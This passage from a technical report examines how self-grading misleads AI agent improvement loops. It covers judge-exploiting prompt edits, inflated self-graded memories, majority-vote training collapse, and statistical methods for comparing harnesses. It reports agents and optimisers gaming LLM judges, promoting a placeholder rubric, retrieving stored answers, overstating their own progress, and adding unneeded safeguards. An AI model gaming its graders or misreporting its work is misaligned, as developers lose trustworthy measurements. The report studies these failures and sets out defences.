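| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The grader is nearly right about A, B and C, which make up 96% of the outputs. Suppose the developer draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Outputs drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
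| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Choosing from eight outputs more than doubles the true quality, but choosing from 100 gives slightly lower quality than taking the first one. The grader is the same in both cases, but the larger search finds the rare outputs that the grader overrates. Repeated rounds of editing also widen the search, so they can have the same effect.

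A self-improvement loop can make a program less capable even when every task is graded correctly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for a benchmark with a time limit. For example, a program might solve 20 tasks, all too slowly to count. If each round's edit speeds up one task enough to count and breaks another, then after ten rounds the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 20 to 10.

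*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* measured a real loop in which an agent repeatedly changed its work. Simulated users the agent couldn't reach determined the true result. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none. When the agent's own verdict decided which changes to keep, the loop accepted everything, and the result ended 19% below the best it had reached. A stronger judge read the full work, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge accepted no false progress. The pilot was small, but it suggests that the information available to a judge may matter more than the judge's capability.

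### Memories that the agent overrates

Some agents learn by saving each question they attempt, along with their answer and a grade, and retrieving similar attempts as examples for later tasks. Without an answer key, these agents usually have to grade their own answers. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini et al., 2026) found that on factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct. GPT-5.4 did so for 41% and GPT-5.4-mini for 54%, though differences in how the researchers established the right answers make the models hard to compare.

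An inflated grade can give a wrong memory more influence in two ways. First, if the agent retrieves highly graded memories more often, it will retrieve the wrong memory more often. Suppose 30 of 100 memories are wrong, and the chance of retrieving a memory with grade $Q$ is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, with $T=0.5$. With accurate grades of 0 for wrong memories and 1 for the rest, the wrong memories make up about 5% of retrievals. If the agent gives all 100 a grade of 1, they make up 30%. Second, even if the agent retrieves memories only by their similarity to the task, it may rely more on an example shown with a high grade.

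Asadolahi and colleagues measured this second effect on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing database queries. The agent passed 90% of its correct queries and 76% of its incorrect ones. They estimate that its error rate was 32% when all the examples it trusted were correct, and rose by 3.8 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share that were wrong. At a 32% error rate, 28% of the attempts that the agent passes are wrong. Using those attempts as examples raises the error rate to 43%, so 39% of the next passed attempts are wrong. With further repetition, the share of wrong examples levels off at 45%, close to the 42% that the researchers observed.

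#### When a second grader can correct the memory

A second grader can correct the memory only if it tracks the truth and doesn't repeat the agent's errors. Asadolahi and colleagues call this the error-independence assumption. Let $b$ be the error in the agent's own grade, and write the second grader's error as $\beta b+\eta$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly it repeats the agent's error and $\eta$ is the unrelated part. Moving the stored grades towards the second grader's verdicts can remove at most this share of the variance in $b$, for $\beta$ below 1:

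$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(\eta)}.$$

If $\eta$ varies as much as $b$, the best possible correction removes half the variance when $\beta=0$, a fifth when $\beta=0.5$ and 1% when $\beta=0.9$. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, any correction makes the grades worse.

The researchers tested several graders on 300 of Claude Haiku 4.5's factual memories. Before correction, the stored grades correlated with the truth at 0.22.

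| Second grader | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the agent's | Stored grades' correlation with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Same model, as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Checker that retrieves outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

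Only the checker with outside evidence helped much. But looking up the answer to a factual question is close to having an answer key, so few agent tasks will allow such a large correction.

On BIRD, the researchers used weaker evidence. Their method lowers a memory's grade if its query failed, returned nothing or gave different results when repeated. It also lowers the grade if the query searched for a name that wasn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied the name from another memory. About 90% of the memories it flagged were wrong. Accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with corrected grades. The correction raised accuracy in both task orders they tried, by 1.9 and 3.9 points.

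Memory built with flawed self-grading still beat having no memory, but by only 1.6 points. The researchers estimated that memory would stop helping once about 41% of the trusted examples were wrong, roughly the level the agent had reached.

An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from an attempt that it graded correctly. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes an agent that used up all its steps on an exhaustive search and then recorded the search as a successful strategy. In another example, an agent had to go back before starting a new search and made it a rule to always go back from a results page. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a study in which models that edit harnesses added safeguards against failures that had never happened, partly because their instructions assumed that failures had occurred. RHO may carry a similar risk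 because it asks for an improvement after every task it diagnoses.

### Prompts that satisfy the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automatic prompt optimisation on contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In one early loop, a model rated codebases from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the rating instructions to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The first model then returned text without any ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 for each missing one. The original ratings had included many 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores on average, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore promoted the placeholder prompt, and only a human audit revealed the problem.

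That loop had reference scores, so the fault was in the scoring program, not in self-grading. In another case, the optimiser did exploit an LLM judge. The judge compared the agent's explanations with ones written by human reviewers and favoured certain terms, so the optimiser added a standard opening full of those terms to every explanation. The judged pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

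A third loop made the agent worse. A data-processing bug had marked some contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as an error, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge. Rewriting its rubric over four rounds did not make its scores exactly match the reference scores more often. Asking the judge to explain before scoring raised exact matches from 42.6% to 51.9%, but this was only five more codebases out of 54, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

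This is one author's account of internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. The ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. Wahi used one model family and usually a single run. The account is good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

### Safeguards around the judge

In response, Wahi divided the loop's work among four roles, so the model that proposes an edit can't also approve it. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit, and a third reviews the draft. Only the fourth, a coordinating agent, can run tests or change the prompt. It applies an edit only after the edit has passed both the review and a set of mechanical checks.

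The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and examples, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still produces output in the expected format. The reviewing model can't overrule a failed check. After applying an edit, the coordinating agent reruns the test cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate has fallen.

In about 50 rounds, these safeguards stopped 13 changes. The review was not enough by itself, because six of the 13 had passed both the mechanical checks and the reviewing model but then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A rejected draft can also be revised up to three times with the reviewer's objections attached, which may teach the drafting model how to satisfy the reviewer.

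Wahi also holds out a fixed set of test cases from the start. The models that write and review edits never see them, and the coordinating agent records only the overall pass rate on them. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats this as evidence that the improvement generalises, but the held-out gain amounts to only two more cases passed.

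Another safeguard is a test case with a reference answer so absurd that no honest agent should pass. Wahi discovered one by accident in a suite where agents with file access scored 47 out of 47 after finding stored answers. In a clean environment without tools, the score was 68.1%.

A developer without an answer key can separate the roles and add mechanical checks with little extra work. Frozen test cases are less useful without labels, because the same grader would score them. They could show that an edit overfits particular tasks, but not that it exploits the grader's preferences. The developer can also test the grader on an impossible case. If the grader accepts an empty patch for a real bug, something is wrong.

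### Training on the majority vote

The same problem arises when self-grading changes the model itself. In majority-vote training, the model answers each question several times, and a program rewards the answers that match the most common one. Most developers who use commercial models can't train them this way, but researchers have followed these loops for much longer than they have followed harness edits.

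He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a study from March, explain why such training sharpens a model towards its initial answers. Let $p$ be the chance that the model gives the answer that is currently most common. The ideal update changes it to

$$p'=\frac{pk}{pk+1-p},$$

where $k$ is greater than 1 and is larger when training lets the model move further from its previous behaviour. If $k$ is 2, an answer with a 40% chance rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether or not it is correct. Actual training moves in smaller steps but in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

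#### Why it helps at first

Earlier work found that majority-vote training raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only made each initial majority answer more common, that accuracy could hardly change. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the model learns across questions. Each update combines many questions, and at practical batch sizes a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong vote does little harm by itself.

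The effect of wrong votes depends on whether they all push the model the same way. Together, 256 updates are 256 times as large as one if they point in the same direction, but only about 16 times as large if their directions are unrelated, because most of them cancel out. Wilson and colleagues measured the updates for five models and found that the useful parts shared a direction, while the errors from wrong votes did not. Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length changed it.

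The match with true labels held at each point examined, but small differences add up, and training on true labels still ended with higher majority-vote accuracy on new problems.

#### Why it later collapses

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on the model's own majority-vote answers matched or beat training on true answers. Then the model agreed with itself more and more while its accuracy fell. Changing the training settings delayed this collapse but rarely prevented it, and even the most stable combination of settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

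In runs of 600 steps each, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems, but the model learned to exploit the reward on 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repeated runs. Training on 32 problems improved scores on other tests even when nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few problems without changing much else.

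Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, an October study, offers a fuller explanation, based on how training on one question affects the others. Suppose each of $N$ questions has two possible answers, and let $z_i$ measure which one the model favours on question $i$, and how strongly. Ding's model of training is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle.$$

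Here $\eta$ is the step size, $F$ is the push towards the answer that the model already favours, $\langle F\rangle$ is its average over all questions, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling between questions. The first term makes the model more certain about each question separately. It weakens as $N$ grows, because each question comes up less often. The second term moves the model towards the same answer on all questions, and it doesn't weaken as $N$ grows.

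While the model is undecided, a slight shared lean towards one answer grows. Once the model is confident about each question, the lean has less effect. With more questions, the model stays undecided for longer, so the lean has more time to become dominant. The number of questions at which collapse begins is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, so doubling the coupling $\lambda$ reduces that number to about a quarter. In Ding's simulations, a collapsing model's agreement with itself rose to almost 100% while its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

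Coupling can also protect a model from collapse. If becoming surer of one answer also makes the model surer of its different answers to other questions, the model may leave the undecided stage before the shared lean takes over. With enough of this coupling, adding questions no longer causes collapse.

Ding also trained a small neural network to compare the sums of two groups of digits. An ordinary version collapsed more often as the number of questions grew. A version designed to cancel any shared lean never collapsed until the lean was added back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory couldn't reliably predict which networks were safe. One network with almost no predicted risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so the experiment doesn't show that He and colleagues' limit of 128 problems is a general rule.

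The two October studies are compatible. Wilson and colleagues show that unrelated errors cancel, but checked how well the errors aligned only during the first 20 steps. Ding shows how a small shared error can grow over a much longer run. A harness may be especially exposed to shared errors because every edit applies to all of the agent's tasks, though this is an inference, since neither study tested harnesses.

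#### Adding evidence to the vote

Several methods delay or reduce collapse. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a method that delays collapse by keeping only questions on which the model's answers agree well. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that using true labels for a well-chosen subset of questions reduces collapse substantially. *JURY-RL* (2026) rewards the majority answer only if a formal proof verifies it. If the proof check is inconclusive, the method penalises the majority answer to keep an unverified consensus from growing.

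Self-validation may also hold up better when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. had models check their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which they combine numbers to reach a target. These solutions are easier to check than most agent tasks. Reward accuracy dipped after about 200 steps and then recovered, while the number of correct solutions kept rising.

### Signs of failure and rules for stopping

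A developer can watch for some signs of failure without an answer key.

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The loop accepts nearly every change | The grader can't tell better from worse |
| Answers to different tasks become more alike | A shared lean is growing |
| Scores rise as reports get longer or repeat the judge's favourite terms | The edits are exploiting the judge |
| The agent passes an impossible test case | It has found the answers, or the scoring is broken |

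A steady record of accepted edits is weak evidence of progress. When all three candidate edits in a round are useless, RHO's rule would still accept one about three times in four, so ten such rounds could produce seven or eight accepted edits without any improvement.

Waiting until the score stops rising is also unsafe. In Wahi's five-output example, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.95 while true quality fell from 0.68 to 0.29. Wahi therefore concludes in his later paper that a stopping rule needs evidence that the optimiser can't influence. His earlier system warns when the pass rate rises on the cases used for optimisation but not on the held-out cases. With four to eight held-out cases, one case changes the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points, so a single warning may be due to chance.

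He et al. propose another measure, the number of training steps before reward accuracy falls below 1%. They say it needs no true labels, but they define reward accuracy by comparing the rewards with those that true answers would give, so a developer would still need some labels to calculate it.

These results suggest a few practical rules:

- Set the maximum number of rounds in advance, and use new tasks in each round where possible.
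- Save every version of the harness, because the latest may be worse than an earlier one.
- Stop, and return to the best earlier version, when performance falls on labelled tasks that the optimiser has never seen.
- Measure the final result on another set of tasks and with different evidence. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that using one judge both to guide updates and to report results rewards the judge's biases.

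Hiding detailed scores from the optimiser may worsen its results only slightly. In the pilot with simulated users, an agent that learned only whether each change had been accepted averaged 110, compared with 113 for one that also saw the measurements.

A developer with no labelled tasks can't apply the third rule and has no reliable way to tell when further rounds have started to do harm. Running one round and then having a human review the edits is safer than running the loop until its own grader no longer detects improvement.

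## Testing whether self-grading picks the better configuration

Even after a single round, the developer must decide whether to keep the edited harness. Self-grades can be used to decide this only if the grader treats both harnesses' runs alike, and even then the developer needs far more tasks than with true labels.

### When the measured order is right

Suppose a harness solves a share $p$ of its tasks, and the grader passes correct runs at rate $s$ and incorrect runs at rate $f$. The measured pass rate is

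$$m = sp + f(1-p) = f+(s-f)\,p.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for harnesses A and B, the constant $f$ drops out of the comparison:

$$m_A-m_B=(s-f)(p_A-p_B).$$

The expected order is therefore right whenever $s$ exceeds $f$, however lenient the grader is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judge quality by the multiplier $s-f$, called Youden's $J$.

The terminal agents that checked their own work had $s=0.90$ and $f=0.39$, so $J=0.51$. At those rates, harnesses that actually solve 60% and 55% of tasks would score 69.6% and 67.1% under self-grading. The better one still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to about 2.5.

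Suppose that the errors of harness B, the weaker one, are more persuasive than A's, and the grader passes 55% of them. B's measured pass rate rises to 74.3%, higher than A's. The grader passes 39% of A's failures, and B overtakes A once the grader passes more than about 45% of B's. Adding tasks makes the developer more likely to find a statistically significant advantage for the wrong harness, and with about 1,500 tasks per harness the chance is 80%.

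Differences of this size do occur. The judge of web-browsing agents described earlier had a false-pass rate that varied by 13 points between agents. For agents that fail 40% of their tasks, that spread alone changes the measured pass rate by about 5 points.

A judge with high overall accuracy can still rank two configurations wrongly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the truth at rate $r$ can misstate a system's score by up to $1-r$ in either direction. Without further assumptions, the judge can rank two systems reliably only if their scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. For a 5-point difference, this requires agreement above 97.5%.

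They also prove that a judge's mistakes can completely reverse a ranking. If the judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every candidate correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right plus some it gets wrong, the best candidate scores lowest.

Fiedler found that two judges ranked a pair of models in the wrong order on real data. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. They could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones ($J$ of 0.09 and 0.18), and did much better with Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). This difference should usually be smaller between two harnesses around one model, but no study here has measured how much smaller.

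### How many tasks the comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the developer needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[m_A(1-m_A)+m_B(1-m_B)\big]}{(m_A-m_B)^2}$$

independent tasks per harness. For true pass rates of 60% and 55%, that is about 1,500 tasks with true labels and 5,200 with self-grades. The number rises so steeply because it depends on the square of the gap, which the grader has roughly halved.

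Running both harnesses on the same tasks reduces the number. If the tasks differ, one harness may simply get an easier set. If they are the same, much of the variation in difficulty cancels:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

Comparing harnesses on the same tasks cancels out differences in task difficulty, which can be large. On the coding benchmark *UserSWE* (2026), average scores had a standard deviation of 0.283 across the 72 tasks, compared with 0.073 across the eleven agents. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$. That is about half what it would be with separate tasks, so the developer needs about half as many tasks per harness.

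Self-grades gain less from pairing because the grader's random mistakes weaken the correlation between the two runs' grades. The table combines Wang's rule with the terminal agents' error rates and assumes the grader errs independently on the two runs. The better harness solves 60% of tasks in each row.

| True gap | True labels, separate tasks | True labels, same tasks | Self-grades, separate tasks | Self-grades, same tasks |
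|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,500 | 770 | 5,200 | 4,500 |
| 10 points | 385 | 190 | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| 20 points | 94 | 47 | 340 | 290 |

If the grader tends to make the same mistake on both runs of a task, more of the error cancels and the values in the last column fall. Retrospective Harness Optimization compared its candidates on ten tasks, which is too few to reliably detect gaps of 40 points or less, even with true pass-or-fail labels.

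Pairwise self-preference also needs large samples. Suppose the judge picks the successful run with probability $c$ when only one of the two succeeded, and otherwise chooses at random. The better harness's expected win rate exceeds 50% by $(c-\tfrac12)$ times the true gap in success rate. With $c=0.7$, about the accuracy of the best judge of full trajectories described earlier, a 5-point gap gives a win rate of 51%, which takes nearly 20,000 tasks to detect. If the judge could recognise pairs with equal outcomes and call them ties, about 4,800 tasks would be enough.

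#### More runs when there are no more tasks

Most developers can't find thousands of tasks, but they can run the same tasks repeatedly, which helps because the result of each attempt depends partly on luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The official tests graded every run, yet an agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

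At the typical level of variation, they calculate that detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 full runs of the benchmark per agent, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 5-point improvement takes two. If self-grading shrinks a 5-point gap to 2.5 points, detecting it takes at least six runs by the same calculation. These figures account only for random variation between attempts at the same 500 tasks, and a different set of tasks might favour the other agent.

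Wang separates those two sources of variation. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. If two models attempt different problems and one solves half of them, it would need to beat the other by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 8 points when they attempt the same problems, and to between 2 and 4 when each model's results are averaged over many attempts.

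Repeating runs helps more when the two systems are similar. Wang compared two versions of one model in training on SWE-bench Verified and found that chance variation between attempts contributed about six times as much error as the choice of tasks. If two harnesses were that similar, a developer with 100 tasks and true labels could detect a 5-point gap with about ten runs per task on each harness. With the terminal agents' self-grades instead of true labels, the developer would need more than 50. The choice of tasks would matter more if an edit helped on only one kind of task, and more runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

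### Correcting self-grades with a few labels

None of these calculations protects against unequal error rates. To detect those, the developer needs some true labels from each harness.

The simplest correction estimates $s$ and $f$ from labelled runs and solves the first equation for $p$:

$$\hat p=\frac{m-\hat f}{\hat s-\hat f}.$$

In the example where the weaker harness wins, the formula gives $(0.696-0.39)/0.51=60\%$ for A and $(0.743-0.55)/0.35=55\%$ for B, which correctly ranks A above B. Epidemiologists developed this formula for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The paper also adds a confidence interval that accounts for chance in both the graded runs and the labels.

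The developer must estimate the rates separately for each harness. Using A's rates to correct B's score would give $(0.743-0.39)/0.51=69\%$, so B's false lead would grow from 5 points to 9. Fiedler's biology comparison shows the same thing happening with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
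| Corrected, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but the interval is too wide to be useful because dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the estimated rates.

This correction can even give a less precise estimate than averaging the labels directly. With the terminal agents' error rates and a harness that solves 60% of its tasks, a corrected estimate from 100 labels is about as precise as a direct average of 42, even with unlimited self-grades. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction beats direct averaging. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect work, that accuracy must be at least 85%. None of the seven judges they tested against this condition met it for Chatbot Arena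 votes, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, the last method in the table, starts from the labels and uses the self-grades to adjust them. For two harnesses on the same tasks, the estimated gap is

$$\hat\Delta = D_{\text{lab}}+\lambda\,(G_{\text{all}}-G_{\text{lab}}),$$

where $D_{\text{lab}}$ is the true gap on the labelled tasks, and $G_{\text{all}}$ and $G_{\text{lab}}$ are the self-graded gaps on all the tasks and on the labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 for an uninformative grader and close to 1 for a very good one. The bracket shows whether the labelled tasks happened to favour one harness. If the labelled tasks are a random sample, any consistent favour the grader shows one harness appears in both $G$ terms and cancels.

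Suppose the developer runs both harnesses on 100 tasks and labels 30 of them. The new harness solves 20 of the 30 and the old one 17, a gap of 10 points. When the agent grades itself on those 30 tasks, it passes 22 of the new harness's runs and 21 of the old one's, a gap of 3.3 points. On all 100 tasks, it passes 72 and 68, a gap of 4 points. With $\lambda=0.3$, the estimate is $10+0.3\times(4-3.3)$, or 10.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to +27, so 30 labelled tasks aren't enough to accept the edit.

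*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a constructed example that is close to a real harness edit. A student adds style rules that make an interview-practice assistant write more plainly, and an LLM judge scores 60 outputs from each version out of 25. The judge finds no difference (−0.08 points, interval −1.15 to +0.98). The student then labels 15 outputs from each version, and the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). The true gain in the constructed data was 1.5 points, but the judge gave longer outputs higher scores, which almost exactly hid the gain.

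In the same example, the judge's agreement with the student's labels was 0.83 out of 1, which many researchers would consider high enough to use its scores directly. In one of Arawjo's simulations with pass-or-fail grades, comparisons using a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still showed a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

A developer who suspects a bias towards length might try to subtract it without labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helps when length is unrelated to quality but does harm when longer answers are better. On one set of ranked answers, the method recovered 58% of the top two answers without the correction and 52% with it. The developer needs labels to know which case applies.

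The two corrections also differ in which old labels they can reuse. Lee and colleagues show that when the new tasks are harder than the labelled ones, prediction-powered inference becomes biased, but their formula still works as long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same. Fiedler's results show that this assumption is risky when the system changes. Fresh labels on the runs being compared avoid both problems.

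### How many labels self-grades can save

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between self-grades and true labels. With $n$ labels among $N$ graded runs, prediction-powered inference is about as precise as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

labels on their own. For a harness that solves 60% of its tasks, the terminal agents' rates give $\rho^2\approx0.30$. One hundred labels among 1,000 graded runs are then worth about 136, and unlimited self-grades would raise that only to 142.

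For a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the self-graded difference and the true difference on each task. Its square is only about 0.17 under the assumptions of the sample-size table. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule that the squared correlation is roughly the fraction by which the number of labels needed falls. Detecting a 5-point gap would therefore take about 630 labelled tasks instead of 770. Arawjo advises aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4, where each label is worth about one and a half labels used without the judge, and dropping the judge if the squared correlation is below 0.2.

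Human preferences are no easier to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices between two chatbot answers 68% of the time. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, using its predictions would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 13%.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated system is right, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. In that case, no unbiased method that labels a random sample can more than double the value of the labels, however many self-grades it uses. The limit is less surprising because it covers only judges no more accurate than one that passes everything, which would agree with the truth exactly as often as the system is right.

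An agent's self-grades can exceed this level. At a 60% success rate, the terminal agents' checks would be right about 78% of the time, so the factor of two isn't a strict ceiling. It would become one if the agents solved more than about 86% of their tasks and the error rates of their checks stayed the same. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, the ceiling rises to four. But the ceiling is a poor guide to the gain a developer will get, which is 1.4 in this example.

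In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, using a model as judge reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. Dorner and colleagues expect larger reductions where checking is much easier than doing the task, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised grader. Their experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the mathematical limit doesn't depend on the model.

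### Estimating accuracy with no labels

Without labels, the developer observes $m$ but not $s$, $f$ or $p$, and one equation can't determine three unknowns. A pass rate of 69.6% could come from an agent that solves 60% of its tasks and passes 39% of its failures, or from one that solves 45% of its tasks and passes 53% of its failures.

Label-free methods assume that some other signal tracks correctness. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) has a second, "student" model label the same data as the LLM under test and measures how consistently the two agree. This measure correlated strongly with the LLM's accuracy and identified the best-performing models. It could help discard poor candidates, but it relies on the two models not making the same mistakes.

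*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found that three models agreed with one another more than with humans when classifying why school students had gone wrong in mathematics tutoring conversations. On the same 100 items, Cohen's kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the human consensus. A developer without the human labels would have seen only the higher figures.

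An intermediate option is to assume limits on the grader's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of true and false passes in the estimate, and its method can allow these rates to vary between kinds of output. The developer can do a rough version by hand. If the harnesses fail about 40% of their tasks and the grader's false-pass rate might differ by 15 points between them, grading errors alone could create a 6-point gap, so a measured lead of 4 points would be very weak evidence that one harness is better.

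### A procedure for deciding

Before looking at any scores, the developer should choose the smallest gain worth having and check that there are enough tasks to detect it. If an edit is expected to add 2 points, a hundred tasks are too few with any grader discussed here. In that case, reading the edit and checking by hand that it works as intended is more informative than a score.

Both harnesses should attempt the same tasks with the same model and settings. New tasks help more than repeated runs, so repetition makes sense mainly once the tasks run out. Three runs per task are a reasonable start if the expected gain is large, and about ten if it is near 5 points.

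The developer should start by drawing about 30 tasks at random and have someone label both harnesses' runs on each task. Arawjo recommends 30 or more labels per system, and no fewer than 15. The labeller shouldn't know which harness produced a run or how the agent graded it. The developer shouldn't use these labels to improve the grading prompt, because the grader would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

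Thirty tasks with one labelled run each can reliably detect only a gap of about 25 points, so this first sample is mostly useful for catching a bad grader. It can't show that two false-pass rates are equal. Distinguishing a false-pass rate of 39% from one of 55% with 80% power takes about 150 labelled failures from each harness. The developer should therefore base the decision on the corrected gap and its interval, even if the estimated error rates look similar.

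| What the labels show | Decision |
|---|---|
| The corrected interval lies wholly above zero | Accept the edit |
| The interval lies wholly below zero | Reject the edit |
| The interval includes zero, and its upper end is below the smallest worthwhile gain | Keep the old harness and stop |
| The interval includes zero, but a worthwhile gain is still possible | Abstain: keep the old harness for now and label more tasks |
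| The grader passes incorrect runs almost as often as correct ones, or $\rho^2$ is below 0.2 | Ignore the self-grades and use the labels alone |

The developer should fix the maximum number of labels in advance. Stopping at the first significant result would accept too many useless edits.

Comparing several candidates requires wider intervals, since one of them is likely to score well by chance. One of Arawjo's tests compared eight prompts for a small model on 20 labelled items, and the highest-scoring prompt was suboptimal 43% of the time. A careful developer would confirm the choice on a held-out set.

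Some decisions need ground truth from the start. One is choosing between two models when one of them is also the judge. Another is whether to adopt an edit that mainly changes how the agent reports its work, such as the rule about short messages, because the edit could change the false-pass rate without changing the work. Decisions about any agent whose mistakes are expensive or hard to undo also need ground truth from the start.

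A developer who can't get any labels should accept an edit only if its measured lead exceeds the sampling error plus the gap that unequal false-pass rates could plausibly create. With the figures above, the lead must exceed sampling error by more than 6 points, which at $J=0.51$ corresponds to a true gain of about 12 points. Most harness edits won't gain that much, and in those cases the developer should keep the old harness.
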